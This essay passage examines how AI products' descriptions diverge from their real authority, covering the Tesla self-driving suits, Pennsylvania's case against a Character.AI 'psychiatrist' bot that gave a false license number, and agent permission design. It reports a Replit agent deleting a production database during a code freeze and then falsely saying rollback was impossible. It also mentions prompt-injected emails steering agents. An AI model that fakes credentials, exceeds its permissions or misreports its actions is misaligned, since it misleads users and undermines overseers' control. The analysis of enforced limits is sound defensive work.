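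LoSavio's case was mainly about a statement on Tesla's website that its cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving, not about the two names. In August 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the case to go ahead for three groups of Full Self-Driving customers (*Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel*, 2025). The groups included only people who had bought before Tesla introduced its arbitration agreement or had opted out of it. Everyone else had to bring disputes to a private arbitrator.

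To sue together, the buyers had to show that practically all of them had been exposed to the statement. Lin reasoned that they almost certainly had, because Tesla sold cars directly, did no traditional advertising, and kept the statement for nearly eight years on its Autopilot page, the main written source of information about the features. Tesla replied that of the more than 11 million people who visited its website in December 2019, only about 14,000 opened that page. Lin was not persuaded, since most visitors to a car company's website aren't buying a self-driving package. The count also left out people with ad blockers and views of other pages that had carried the statement.

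The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed on October 16, 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla’s Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the three judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen. Ehsan (2026), in *Tesla Just Won in Court*, adds that customers could complete a purchase without opening the Autopilot page. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that had filed a brief supporting Tesla, summarizes the ruling as finding that the buyers failed to prove classwide exposure. The decision does not bind courts in other cases and leaves open whether the hardware statement was true. The buyers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to consider the question, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

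This ruling is compatible with the DMV's. The DMV was protecting the public, so it had to show that Tesla's advertising was misleading, but it didn't have to show which customers had read it. The buyers want money back, and a buyer who never saw a false statement didn't pay because of it. The two cases also concern different words. Everyone who paid for Full Self-Driving saw its name, so a class action about the name would have had much less trouble proving that buyers saw it.

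The maker of the inbox assistant could use the same defense. If the words "cannot send mail" appeared only in the documentation, the maker could argue that most customers had never opened it. That argument would fail if the words appeared on the screen where everyone connects their account.

#### What the disclaimers did in the buyers' case

Tesla also argued that its disclosures had corrected any false belief. It had said on its website that self-driving features depended on software testing and regulatory approval, and had described the technology as driver assistance in manuals and contracts. Lin decided that neither corrected the hardware claim. A buyer could believe both that the car had all the hardware it needed and that regulators hadn't yet approved the software. The manuals described what the car could do at the time, so they didn't contradict a claim about what it would be able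 to do later.

The notice about approval may have made things worse. Lin noted that a trial could examine whether it had lulled buyers into blaming regulators for the delay. LoSavio had evidence that Tesla had never applied for the approval it needed to deploy a car at Level 3 or above in California. If so, the disclaimer helped keep the claim credible by giving buyers an innocent explanation for why the feature hadn't arrived.

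Tesla's correction, a notice about approval, was on the same Autopilot page as the hardware claim. If the website figures mean the court can't assume that buyers read the claim, it can't assume that they read the correction either. Tesla can still point to its manuals, contracts and waivers, but those are about supervising the car today.

### Pennsylvania's complaint about "Emilie"

Character.AI, run by Character Technologies, lets people chat with characters that its users have created. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed against the company on May 1, reports more than 18 million characters and more than 20 million monthly users.

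An investigator for the state opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry", which brought up many characters. He picked "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By April 17, 2026, the character had about 45,500 user interactions. The complaint doesn't define an interaction, so the number of users may be much smaller.

The investigator told Emilie that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it answered, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, to have practiced for seven years and to be registered in the UK. He then asked about Pennsylvania. The chatbot claimed to be licensed there too and gave a license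 number, PS306189, which is not valid for practicing medicine in the state.

According to WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company*, the state's position is that such chatbots deceive people into thinking they are getting advice from a licensed professional. But the complaint makes only one legal claim, that the company practiced medicine without a license. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to "hold forth" as authorized to practice, including by using a title such as "physician". The state doesn't need to show that anyone was hurt, and it asks only for an order telling the company to stop.

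Disclaimers help the company less under a law that bans claiming to be a doctor than they would in a deception case. A human impostor couldn't escape such a law by putting a notice in the waiting room. But the law has to make some allowance for fiction, since an actor who plays a doctor on television isn't practicing medicine.

### Fiction labels and characters that users write

Character.AI says that its characters are fictional and that its labels warn users to treat everything the characters write as fiction. This defense is better than it might seem, because "You are her patient" reads like the opening of a role-play, and many people who chose the character Emilie probably wanted one.

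A user who asks about a license in their own state may be stepping outside the story to find out whether the advice is real. The chatbot answered in character, claiming that the license was real. The general label saying that nothing was real contradicted this specific, personal claim rather than qualifying it, and the false claim was the one that answered the user's question.

Users create the characters, which also matters for the company's liability. A user presumably wrote Emilie's description, and US law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. It is much less clear whether this protection covers text from a company's own model. Character.AI's model generated the claims about medical school, seven years of practice and a license number, and the company's search page offered the character to someone looking for psychiatry.

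#### Spotlight PA's test

A reporter for Spotlight PA, a nonprofit newsroom, tried something similar on other companion and role-playing services. In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, White (2026) reports that chatbots on five of them (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers. Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

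How the reporter got these answers affects what they prove. On some services he chose a ready-made character, and on others he wrote a description that would produce a doctor. Replika's chatbot at first declined to give medical advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It produced a license number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A user who invents that role for a chatbot is unlikely to believe it.

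Talkie is more worrying because its "Dr. Jenna" already existed, so a user could come across her without having invented any part of her. The character's profile listed more than 37,000 "connectors". Dr. Jenna suggested that the reporter's symptoms might come from depression, claimed five years of practice and gave "12345" as her license number. The test shows that all five services can produce false credentials, but not that all five offer them to unsuspecting people.

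Kindroid explained that a model playing a physician invents a plausible license number just as it would invent a patient's history, and that it can't search the state's registry. This is probably an accurate explanation of why the number is false, but it doesn't explain why a user would know that. Replika told White that its product "is not a medical triage service and has never offered itself as one".

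The general-purpose chatbots behaved better, which suggests that false license numbers are avoidable. A company could let a character be a doctor in a story and still train the model to drop the role when someone asks for real credentials. The model would then correct users when they try to check, which a label at the top of the screen can't do.

#### The case after the bankruptcy

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December it said that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running.

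The bankruptcy doesn't by itself end Pennsylvania's case. Federal law pauses most lawsuits against a bankrupt company, but it makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulations, as long as they aren't collecting money. Pennsylvania wants an order, not damages. The sale may matter more, because an order against Character Technologies might do little if another company is running the chatbots. The state might then have to bring the buyer into the case or sue it separately.

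### Laws on implied licenses

Pennsylvania had to use an old licensing law because it had no law about chatbots that claim to be professionals. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in May that at least five states had passed laws restricting chatbots or requiring disclosures.

California bans people from using certain titles and phrases to suggest falsely that they have a healthcare license. AB 489, which took effect in January 2026, extends those bans to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. It covers both a system's advertising and its "functionality", which would include what a chatbot writes in a conversation. It also prohibits terms implying that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The boards that license each profession can enforce the law, and each use of a banned term counts as a separate violation.

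Under a law like AB 489, Pennsylvania could have pointed to the word "doctor" and the license number instead of having to argue that software can practice medicine. Character.AI could still have argued that a fiction label removes the implication of a license, and a court would have had to decide. AB 489 covers only healthcare, so it wouldn't apply to a "robot lawyer".

Other states go further. Nevada prohibits companies from representing an AI system as a therapist, psychiatrist or other mental healthcare provider. Illinois bans AI therapy unless a licensed professional provides it. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

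Some lawmakers rely on notices instead. California requires companion chatbots to tell children that they are talking to AI. In March 2026, Pennsylvania's Senate passed a bill that would make chatbots frequently remind users that they are not interacting with a person, though White reported in June that the House committee had not voted on it. Such a reminder would have done little to correct Emilie's claim to be licensed, because a user can accept that they are talking to software and still think it has some kind of medical approval.

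### Whether notices change what people do

Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White that she wasn't convinced disclaimers get through to users, who often enter their symptoms into a chatbot as they would into a search engine. Experiments have had more mixed results, which seem to depend on what people believed before they saw the disclaimer.

A notice can have a large effect on people who thought they were dealing with a human. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. An undisclosed voice chatbot sold as well as skilled human workers, but when it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80 percent. The disclosure didn't necessarily lead customers to better decisions, since the offer was the same either way.

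In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people identical answers to patients' questions, labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI or both. People found the advice less reliable and were less willing to follow it when the label said AI was involved. However, they were judging scenarios rather than deciding what to do about their own symptoms.

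We can't infer much from either result about users of Character.AI, who already know that it is a chatbot service. In a slightly more relevant experiment, *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot* (Ho, Hancock and Miner, 2018), 98 people talked about their feelings or about neutral facts with a partner they believed was either a person or a chatbot. A person actually typed all the replies. Talking about feelings had much the same benefits whichever partner people thought they had. Knowing that "this is not a real person" may therefore do little to weaken a conversation's emotional effect.

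Notices about manipulation have also done less than one might hope, as with the "Sponsored" labels and the briefing on dark patterns described earlier.

A driving system's name and the emphasis of its description can affect what people believe it can do, even when everything they read is accurate. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Singer and Jenness (2020) described the same system to 90 people. Some learned about "AutonoDrive", with the emphasis on what it could do, and others about "DriveAssist", with the emphasis on its limits and the driver's duties. The AutonoDrive group came away with a more inflated idea of the system's abilities. The experiment changed the name and the emphasis together, so it can't separate their effects, but it suggests that a company can't fix a misleading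 impression just by including the facts somewhere.

None of these experiments tested the notice that Character.AI relies on. A direct test would give people with real but minor health questions a chatbot that claims to be a doctor, show a fiction label to only some of them, and record whether they follow its advice or contact a real doctor. It could also include a version that stops playing a doctor when someone asks about its license. The companies could run much of this test, since they control the labels and store the conversations.

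## How an agent comes to hold more authority than its description states

Tesla and Character.AI got into trouble over products that fell short of their descriptions. The inbox assistant is described as drafting replies but can do more, and its maker may never have decided that it should. An agent's authority can grow through small steps that each look reasonable at the time, while its description stays the same.

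### Where the extra authority comes from

An agent that works on someone's behalf often signs in to that person's account. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells users to select the account that already has access to the information they need. That is sensible advice, but the account's access was meant for a human. An agent with the same access could read ten-year-old mail that the owner rarely opens, and could delete all of it much faster than a person could.

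Microsoft's documentation for Entra Agent ID, a system that gives agents their own identities, uses the example of Alice, who lets an agent schedule her meetings. The agent can manage only Alice's calendar, because access that a user delegates can't exceed the user's own. This limit protects her colleagues but does little to protect Alice, because the agent can still manage her whole calendar.

An app may also request more access than its job requires. Google's scope for drafting email, for example, also allows sending it. Some providers let users authorize related services in the same step, so a person connecting their email might also grant access to other services. Access can also widen later. In its July 2026 guidance on agent permissions, Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the work seems read-only. The team then wants the agent to fix the problems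 it finds, which requires write access. Instead of redesigning the role, the team grants broader access than it intended.

Combining a new tool with existing ones can give an agent authority that none of them gives alone. Suppose the inbox assistant gets a web browser to look up train times. Many websites let anyone who controls a mailbox reset the password for the account linked to it. The assistant could now request a reset at an online shop, read the code in the user's mail and sign in, although nobody gave it access to the shop. Microsoft warns that an agent's connections to email, files and a code repository can each look low-risk but together give it far-reaching access.

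An agent can also pass work to other agents. The inbox assistant has no calendar permission, but if it asks a calendar agent to "sort out Friday", the calendar agent might cancel three meetings. Microsoft recommends that every service in the chain check the agent's role and scope on each request, even if an earlier step has already done so. Administrators can also spread permissions by accident when they create many agents from one template. In Entra, a permission granted to the template can pass automatically to every agent made from it, which saves repeated consent requests but copies any mistake.

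Updates can also widen access. Anthropic's Gmail connector, for example, gained the ability to send email. OpenAI made a similar change to four ChatGPT apps that connect to file storage and project-management services. According to OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps*, the new versions added actions, including some that change data, and some of these involved different scopes. OpenAI told administrators to review the scopes and reauthorize the apps where needed, but such a notice helps only if administrators read it.

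Users can increase an agent's autonomy while trying to finish a single task. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that an approval request may include an "Always allow" button, which lets ChatGPT take supported actions without asking again. OpenAI doesn't offer the button for actions that need extra safety review, or to members of employer-managed workspaces. Reversing the choice takes more work than making it, because switching to a stricter setting leads to more approval requests but leaves ChatGPT with access to the account until the user disconnects it.

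### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing permission

Suppose the maker of the inbox assistant writes "ask before deleting" in its *prompt*, the text that tells the model how to behave. The model generates its next action from that sentence, the user's requests and the contents of the emails. It will usually ask. But in a long session the software may shorten the conversation and drop the instruction, or an email may contain hidden text telling the assistant to delete something. The model might also treat "clean up my inbox" as the approval it needed. In each case the deletion goes ahead because the assistant's account has permission to delete emails.

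If the assistant's credential doesn't permit deletion, the mail server will reject any delete command the model generates, whatever the prompt or the emails contained.

In *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, Lambert (2026) writes that prompts are weak controls because "the control and the actor live in the same location". Lambert, who built a personal assistant that can write to his own records, put the control in the *harness*, the ordinary software that runs a model and carries out its commands. A harness can hold every deletion until the user clicks a button, which enforces "ask before deleting" while still letting the assistant delete mail when the user wants it to. This works only if the harness covers every route to the mailbox, because an agent that can also run its own code with the same credential could delete mail without the user's click.

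The company that runs the accounts can also refuse to grant some permissions at all. In Entra, even an administrator can't make an agent a Global Administrator or let it edit every user's account. According to the summary in Microsoft's documentation, agents can have only lower-privileged roles, "such as a reader role", but the list of permitted roles includes Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which are for managing an organization's email and shared files. A customer who read only the summary would underestimate how much authority an agent can have.

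Instructions are still necessary because permissions are too coarse to express some rules. No mail server can enforce "don't promise a client anything before I've seen the contract". But an instruction works only if the model interprets it correctly, and OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission for steps nobody had authorized. It makes sense to use instructions for matters of judgment and enforced limits for actions where a mistake would do serious harm.

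### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds and runs software. He had called a *code freeze*, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". It still deleted his production database, which is the live database a working product depends on, as opposed to a development copy used for testing.

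The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later posted that "the rollback did work", according to LatestLY. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. Lemkin also accused the agent of hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports, according to NDTV.

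The agent's answer would have been hard to check by reading about the rollback feature. The Stack quotes a description saying that Replit's rollback covers "any database changes" but also that it affects the "entire development environment", which leaves it unclear whether the live database was included. The false answer also spread to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, which said Lemkin could not roll back the changes while also quoting Replit as saying it had backups.

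Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also worked on its rollback system and on a "planning-only" mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Tom's Hardware reports that a code freeze was also supposed to hold from then on.

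Lemkin asked how anyone could use a tool in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". Masad's main fix was to keep the agent from reaching the production database while it is developing software, so that it can't delete the database however badly it follows instructions. Restricting access is the better place to start, because Replit can test whether a connection exists much more easily than it can establish that a model will always obey. A planning-only mode would similarly enforce a code freeze, as long as the software blocks changes while the mode is on.

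Separating the databases doesn't stop the agent from making false reports. Its remark that it "panicked instead of thinking" was generated text, like its claim about rollback, and is poor evidence of why the deletion happened.

Other companies have had similar accidents since. Lambert recounts that in April 2026 a company founder said a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and all its backups with one call to a cloud provider. A backup offers little protection if the agent's credential can delete it too.

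### What the inbox assistant can do alone

With each tool, the inbox assistant can do alone whatever the credential allows, except actions that the software blocks until the user approves them. Instructions in the prompt do not reduce this authority.

Suppose the harness enforces "ask before sending", but "ask before deleting" is only a line in the prompt. Suppose also that the assistant can reach the mailbox only through four tools, each of which does only what its description states.

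| Tool | What the credential allows | Approval that software enforces | What the assistant can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Search and open every message and attachment | None | Read the whole mailbox, including password-reset codes |
| Write drafts | Create, change and discard drafts | None | Write to any addressee, or overwrite a draft the user started |
| Send mail | Send to anyone from the user's address | Every message, while the setting is on | Nothing with the setting on; send anything with it off |
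| Trash mail | Move any message to the trash | None | Trash any number of messages |

"Drafts replies" describes part of one row. It also implies some reading, since the assistant has to see the message it is answering, but most people wouldn't take it to mean reading every attachment from the past ten years. The assistant can also trash mail without anyone's approval, which the phrase doesn't suggest. The description is accurate about sending only as long as one setting stays on.

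Reading the table row by row also misses what the tools can do together. The assistant could find a bank's fraud warning and trash it before the user saw it. It would have no reason to do this on its own, but an attacker might get it to by hiding instructions in another email.

What the inbox assistant can do without approval depends on its settings, even when the credential stays the same. ChatGPT offers up to four permission settings for apps. "Always ask" would require approval for every action, and "Allow read actions" would let the assistant search and read without asking. "Allow low-risk actions" would add any action the software classified as low-risk. OpenAI gives sending email and deleting records as examples of actions that may need more review, so those would probably still require approval. "Allow all actions" would let the assistant use all four tools freely.

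For the description "drafts replies" to be accurate, the maker would have to remove the product's permission to trash mail, block sending in its own software with no setting to turn it back on, and limit the product to opening conversations the user asked about. Alternatively, the maker could keep all the features and change the description.

### How one product's authority varies between users

The inbox assistant connects to one kind of account, so its maker could write a single table for every customer. OpenAI can't do that for Dots, the personal agents it launched on September 29, 2026, because each dot uses whatever apps its owner has connected. A dot also has its own computer and keeps working between conversations.

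OpenAI describes the role of its dots in very broad terms. Its *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything", and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* calls them "proactive personal assistants". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using one to delegating work to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. These phrases suggest how much work a dot might take on, but users can't learn from them what their own dot can reach.

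Since December 2, a dot has also been able to sign in to some websites with saved logins. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) sets out the controls that OpenAI describes in its help pages. They give very different results depending on what someone connects:

| What the user connects | What the dot can reach | What OpenAI says the user must approve or do |
|---|---|---|
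| No accounts | Websites, through a browser on OpenAI's computers | Approve each new site, if the user has chosen "Always ask" |
| A work account | Whatever the account and its authorization cover | Depends on what the user lets the dot do alone |
| A login for a shop | The user's account at the shop | Approve the login, and later any payment |
| A login for a bank, if the site is supported | The user's bank account | Approve the login, and personally make any transfer or password change |

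An approved login lasts until the website's session expires, so the user doesn't have to approve each visit. To end it sooner, they have to clear the dot's cookies. A person who let a dot check one order in the morning may forget by evening that it is still signed in.

It isn't always clear which of these protections are enforced. Xcelcor reports that a dot is "designed to ask" before a payment, which could describe either an instruction to the model or a block in the software. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also mentions Custom Rules, which let users set preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. A separate check is stronger than another instruction in the prompt because it doesn't rely entirely on the model that chose the action, but it can still miss bad actions.

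A dot's authority may also start with a decision by someone other than its user. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that dots became available by default in eligible business, education and healthcare workspaces on November 18, unless an administrator opted out. Members still had to create a dot and connect accounts to it. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses and let them join meetings.

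Readers of OpenAI's general description, "built to handle everything," would expect more than a drafting tool, so it isn't an understatement like "drafts replies." But it gives little guidance to a user deciding whether to connect another account, because the effect depends on which accounts they have already connected.

### Least privilege and its cost

*Least privilege* is the principle of granting only the access a task needs. In its July guidance, Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named human owner and a written purpose, and then building its roles around small tasks, such as creating a draft support ticket. Each role should specify which resources and data the agent can access and what it can do with them. Separate roles should cover reading data and changing it, and actions such as deleting or exporting should require extra approval.

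Microsoft also recommends *just-in-time* access, in which an agent normally has few permissions and gets more only while a job requires them. The inbox assistant might normally just read and draft. If the user asked it to clear out old newsletters, it could get permission for ten minutes to trash mail from those senders. Google's scopes aren't that specific, so the maker would have to enforce the restriction in its own software. The extra permission has to expire automatically, because otherwise, as Microsoft points out, temporary access becomes permanent.

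OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, a guide for developers of ChatGPT plugins, similarly tells them to request only the scopes they need and to use confirmation prompts for destructive actions. Following that advice takes effort, and the benefit is avoiding an accident. Microsoft says the fastest way to create long-term risk is to grant broad administrator roles to get a trial running and never narrow them. It also warns against bundling unrelated permissions to reduce friction. Both shortcuts are tempting because they save time immediately.

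Narrow access can also make an agent less useful. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* acknowledges that AI products can be more helpful when connected to apps and the web, and that some of the resulting risks, especially hidden malicious instructions, are not yet fully addressed. Ortiz had been one of the biggest skeptics of proactive agents, but was amazed by what a dot noticed without any request. Least privilege assumes that somebody can define the task in advance, but someone who wants an agent to find problems they haven't thought of can't easily list the data it will need.

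Noticing a problem mostly requires reading, while fixing it requires an action, so the conflict between broad access and limited authority is smaller than it looks. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a dot sees that a television the user bought has dropped in price, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The dot needs broad access to notice the price drop, but it doesn't need permission to act until the user agrees. However, an agent that reads everything and can also send messages or visit websites could leak what it reads, so the case for broad read access depends on enforced limits on where the data can go.

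How inconvenient approvals are also depends on how the maker designs them. Someone who sends 40 emails a day and takes five seconds to approve each one would spend a little over three minutes a day on "ask before sending". At the same speed, approving the deletion of 500 newsletters one by one would take about 42 minutes, and most people would turn the setting off long before they finished. A single request that listed the senders and the number of messages would take a few seconds to read, and the software could then allow only those deletions.

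## What a disclosure of an agent's authority should contain

Even when an agent's access is narrow, the person connecting an account needs to know what the agent can do with that account. They can't learn this from a role word such as "assistant". Researchers have proposed levels of autonomy for agents, much like the SAE levels for driving systems. A maker could put its agent's level on a product page, but the level would leave out most of what a mailbox owner would want to know.

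### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels describe what is left for the user to do:

- At L1 the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps on request.
- At L2 the user is a collaborator. Both sides plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
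- At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work, and asks for preferences and feedback along the way.
- At L4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off.
- At L5 the user is an observer, who can read the logs and switch the agent off but can't otherwise intervene.

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels of autonomy with one agent. At every level it has the same model, tools and computer, and receives the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. At L1, the user opens a browser and the agent suggests search terms. At L5, the agent delivers a finished report with charts. Developers therefore choose how much autonomy an agent has, which doesn't follow automatically from its capability.

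They also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, which depends on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

Some product names fit these levels better than others. Feng and colleagues think "copilot" suits L1, where the user stays in charge. They put OpenAI's Operator at L2, although they use "operator" for the user's role at L1.

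### The A0 to A4 scale

Mehdi Shajari's *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* includes a scale that runs from only observing (A0) to delegating work to other agents (A4). The scale comes from a sample profile for agents that trade shares. The paper keeps the levels separate from permission and doesn't present them as universal.

Autonomy is only one of eleven components of authority in that profile. The others include the permitted actions, the accounts and securities they apply to, financial limits, required approvals and an expiry date. In a filled-in example, an agent may place orders of up to $30,000 for three named stocks, but needs human approval above $20,000. It may not withdraw cash or change its risk policy. Its maximum autonomy is A3. The account's owner can learn from that rating that the agent can trade by itself, but not what its other permissions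 and limits are.

### Where the inbox assistant falls

Suppose, as before, that software enforces approval for sending, while "ask before deleting" is only a line in the prompt.

| How the assistant works | User's role | Level for sending | Level for trashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user picks a message, asks for a draft and approves the send | Operator (L1) | A2 | A3 |
| The assistant works through new mail and stops only for approval to send | Approver (L4) | A2 | A3 |
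| The assistant answers routine mail with "ask before sending" off | Close to observer (L5) | A3 | A3 |

The assistant has the same access to the mailbox in every row. The user's role changes from L1 to L4 only because the assistant chooses which messages to answer, and the A levels don't change. The product also has no single A level, because it needs approval to send messages but not to trash them. A maker who had to print one level could choose A2, which is correct for sending, and leave out that the assistant can trash messages without approval.

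Even well-defined levels can't rank every pair of agents by authority. Shajari ranks one authority at or below another when it is no more permissive in any respect. For example, assistant *X* can send mail after approval but can't trash it, while assistant *Y* can trash mail without approval but can't send it. Each is more permissive than the other in one respect, so the two can't be ranked, but a level number would have to put one above the other or call them equal. A user worried about losing mail should choose *X*, and one worried about an embarrassing message might prefer *Y*.

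Buyers would also have to know which scale a number came from. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, Level 4 means the user approves actions. In Shajari's, it means the agent can delegate. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a proposal for organizations' computer systems, it means the system can also take highly critical actions within a bounded area.

Some scales add a second measure. The AAM/5C model includes how critical an action is and whether the system can reverse it. *ARC* rates robots by both autonomy and how closely they touch people, and a robot that gives physical assistance can't go above A2. For a mailbox, reversibility would be the more useful addition, because a user can restore a message from the trash but can't recall one already sent to a client.

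### What 30 products disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what companies reveal about agents already on sale. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidates and kept 30. Each product had to pursue broad goals with limited supervision, make at least three tool calls by itself, change things on a computer and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills, and important by at least one measure, such as having a developer worth at least $1 billion. The final list has 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business agents.

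For each product, the researchers filled in 45 fields covering the product itself, the company's accountability, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interactions with other systems, and safety. They relied on public information up to the end of 2025 and didn't test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments.

| What the researchers found | Products out of 30 |
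|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop it, although it runs autonomously | 4 |
| Detailed records of the agent's actions | 10 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| No documented default for telling people that it is AI | 21 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |
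| A system card (a report on testing and risks) for the agent, not just its model | 4 |

The researchers assigned the autonomy levels themselves, using the five user roles, so there is no count of companies that state a level. They put chat assistants at L1 to L3 in ordinary use and browser agents at L4 to L5. ChatGPT's interface ranges from answering questions at L1 to acting on websites at L4. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate when a request will have consequences outside the chat.

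Approval rules also vary. Three command-line products request approval before sensitive steps such as editing files. Four browser agents request it only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval by default, but those that start automatically can run without it, so a customer who knows only the default could wrongly assume that an agent running overnight needs approval.

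The researchers found no information for 17 percent of all fields and for 56 percent of the fields on safety, evaluation and social impact. Where a field is blank, the company may have run tests and kept the results private, but customers can't rely on results they can't see.

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had similar gaps. It examined 67 systems and found published safety policies for 13, internal safety evaluations for 5 and external ones for 6. Comparing the two editions can't show whether disclosure is improving, because the second covers fewer and more prominent products.

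### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a description of an agent's authority, but only for some uses. It defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider specifies, including in sales material, instructions and technical documentation. The advertisement "Your replies, drafted" would therefore help define the inbox assistant's purpose. But an agent's permissions can exceed its intended purpose. For example, an agent intended for drafting may hold a credential that also lets it delete emails.

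For high-risk systems, the provider must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, capabilities, limitations and arrangements for human oversight. Organizations that use such a system must follow the instructions, and employers must tell workers before using one on them. A provider would struggle to explain human oversight without saying what the system does unsupervised, so the instructions should reveal something about its authority. But they don't have to list its credentials, and they go to the organization, not to everyone the agent deals with.

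The inbox assistant probably wouldn't be high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applicants' CVs and deciding who gets a loan. An employer who used the assistant to rank emailed job applications might bring it into that category.

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last revised in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Only one of the standards had appeared by the October revision.

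The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI wasn't postponed. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* explains that providers must build the notice into systems designed to interact directly with people. In announcing its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) mentions AI agents alongside chatbots, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood lists agents among the systems this duty covers. According to TrustArc, a privacy-software company, the notice isn't required when it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with AI.

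The inbox assistant's settings probably determine whether people who receive its mail must get this notice. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists four conditions for the duty, including that the system communicates directly with the person. A recipient is arguably communicating with the user when the user reads a draft and sends it, but is communicating with the assistant when it replies by itself. Even then, the recipient wouldn't learn from the notice whether the assistant can trash their reply before anyone reads it.

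US state rules mostly concern identity too. California bans using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a customer clearly asks, and requires licensed professionals to disclose it in high-risk interactions even if nobody asks. California also requires developers of the most powerful models to publish each model's intended uses and general restrictions, but this information doesn't cover the accounts that somebody later connects to the model.

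| Rule | Applies from | What people learn | Does it reach permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice of AI | August 2026 | They are dealing with AI | No |
| EU machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026, or December 2026 for systems already on sale | AI made the content | No |
| EU instructions for high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Purpose, capabilities, limits and oversight | Partly |
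| California bot law | July 2019 | A bot is selling or campaigning | No |
| Utah AI disclosure law | May 2024 | They are dealing with AI | No |
| California frontier model law | January 2026 | A model's intended uses and restrictions | No |

None of these rules would require the maker of the inbox assistant to tell ordinary users that the assistant can trash mail. Deception laws might punish a maker who denied this, but only after someone found out.

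### A minimum disclosure

A useful disclosure would help users decide whether to connect an account and what to monitor afterwards. They need to know what the agent can do, what it can do without asking, and what they could undo. They also need to know which limits the software enforces, because someone who trusts "ask before deleting" may not keep a backup.

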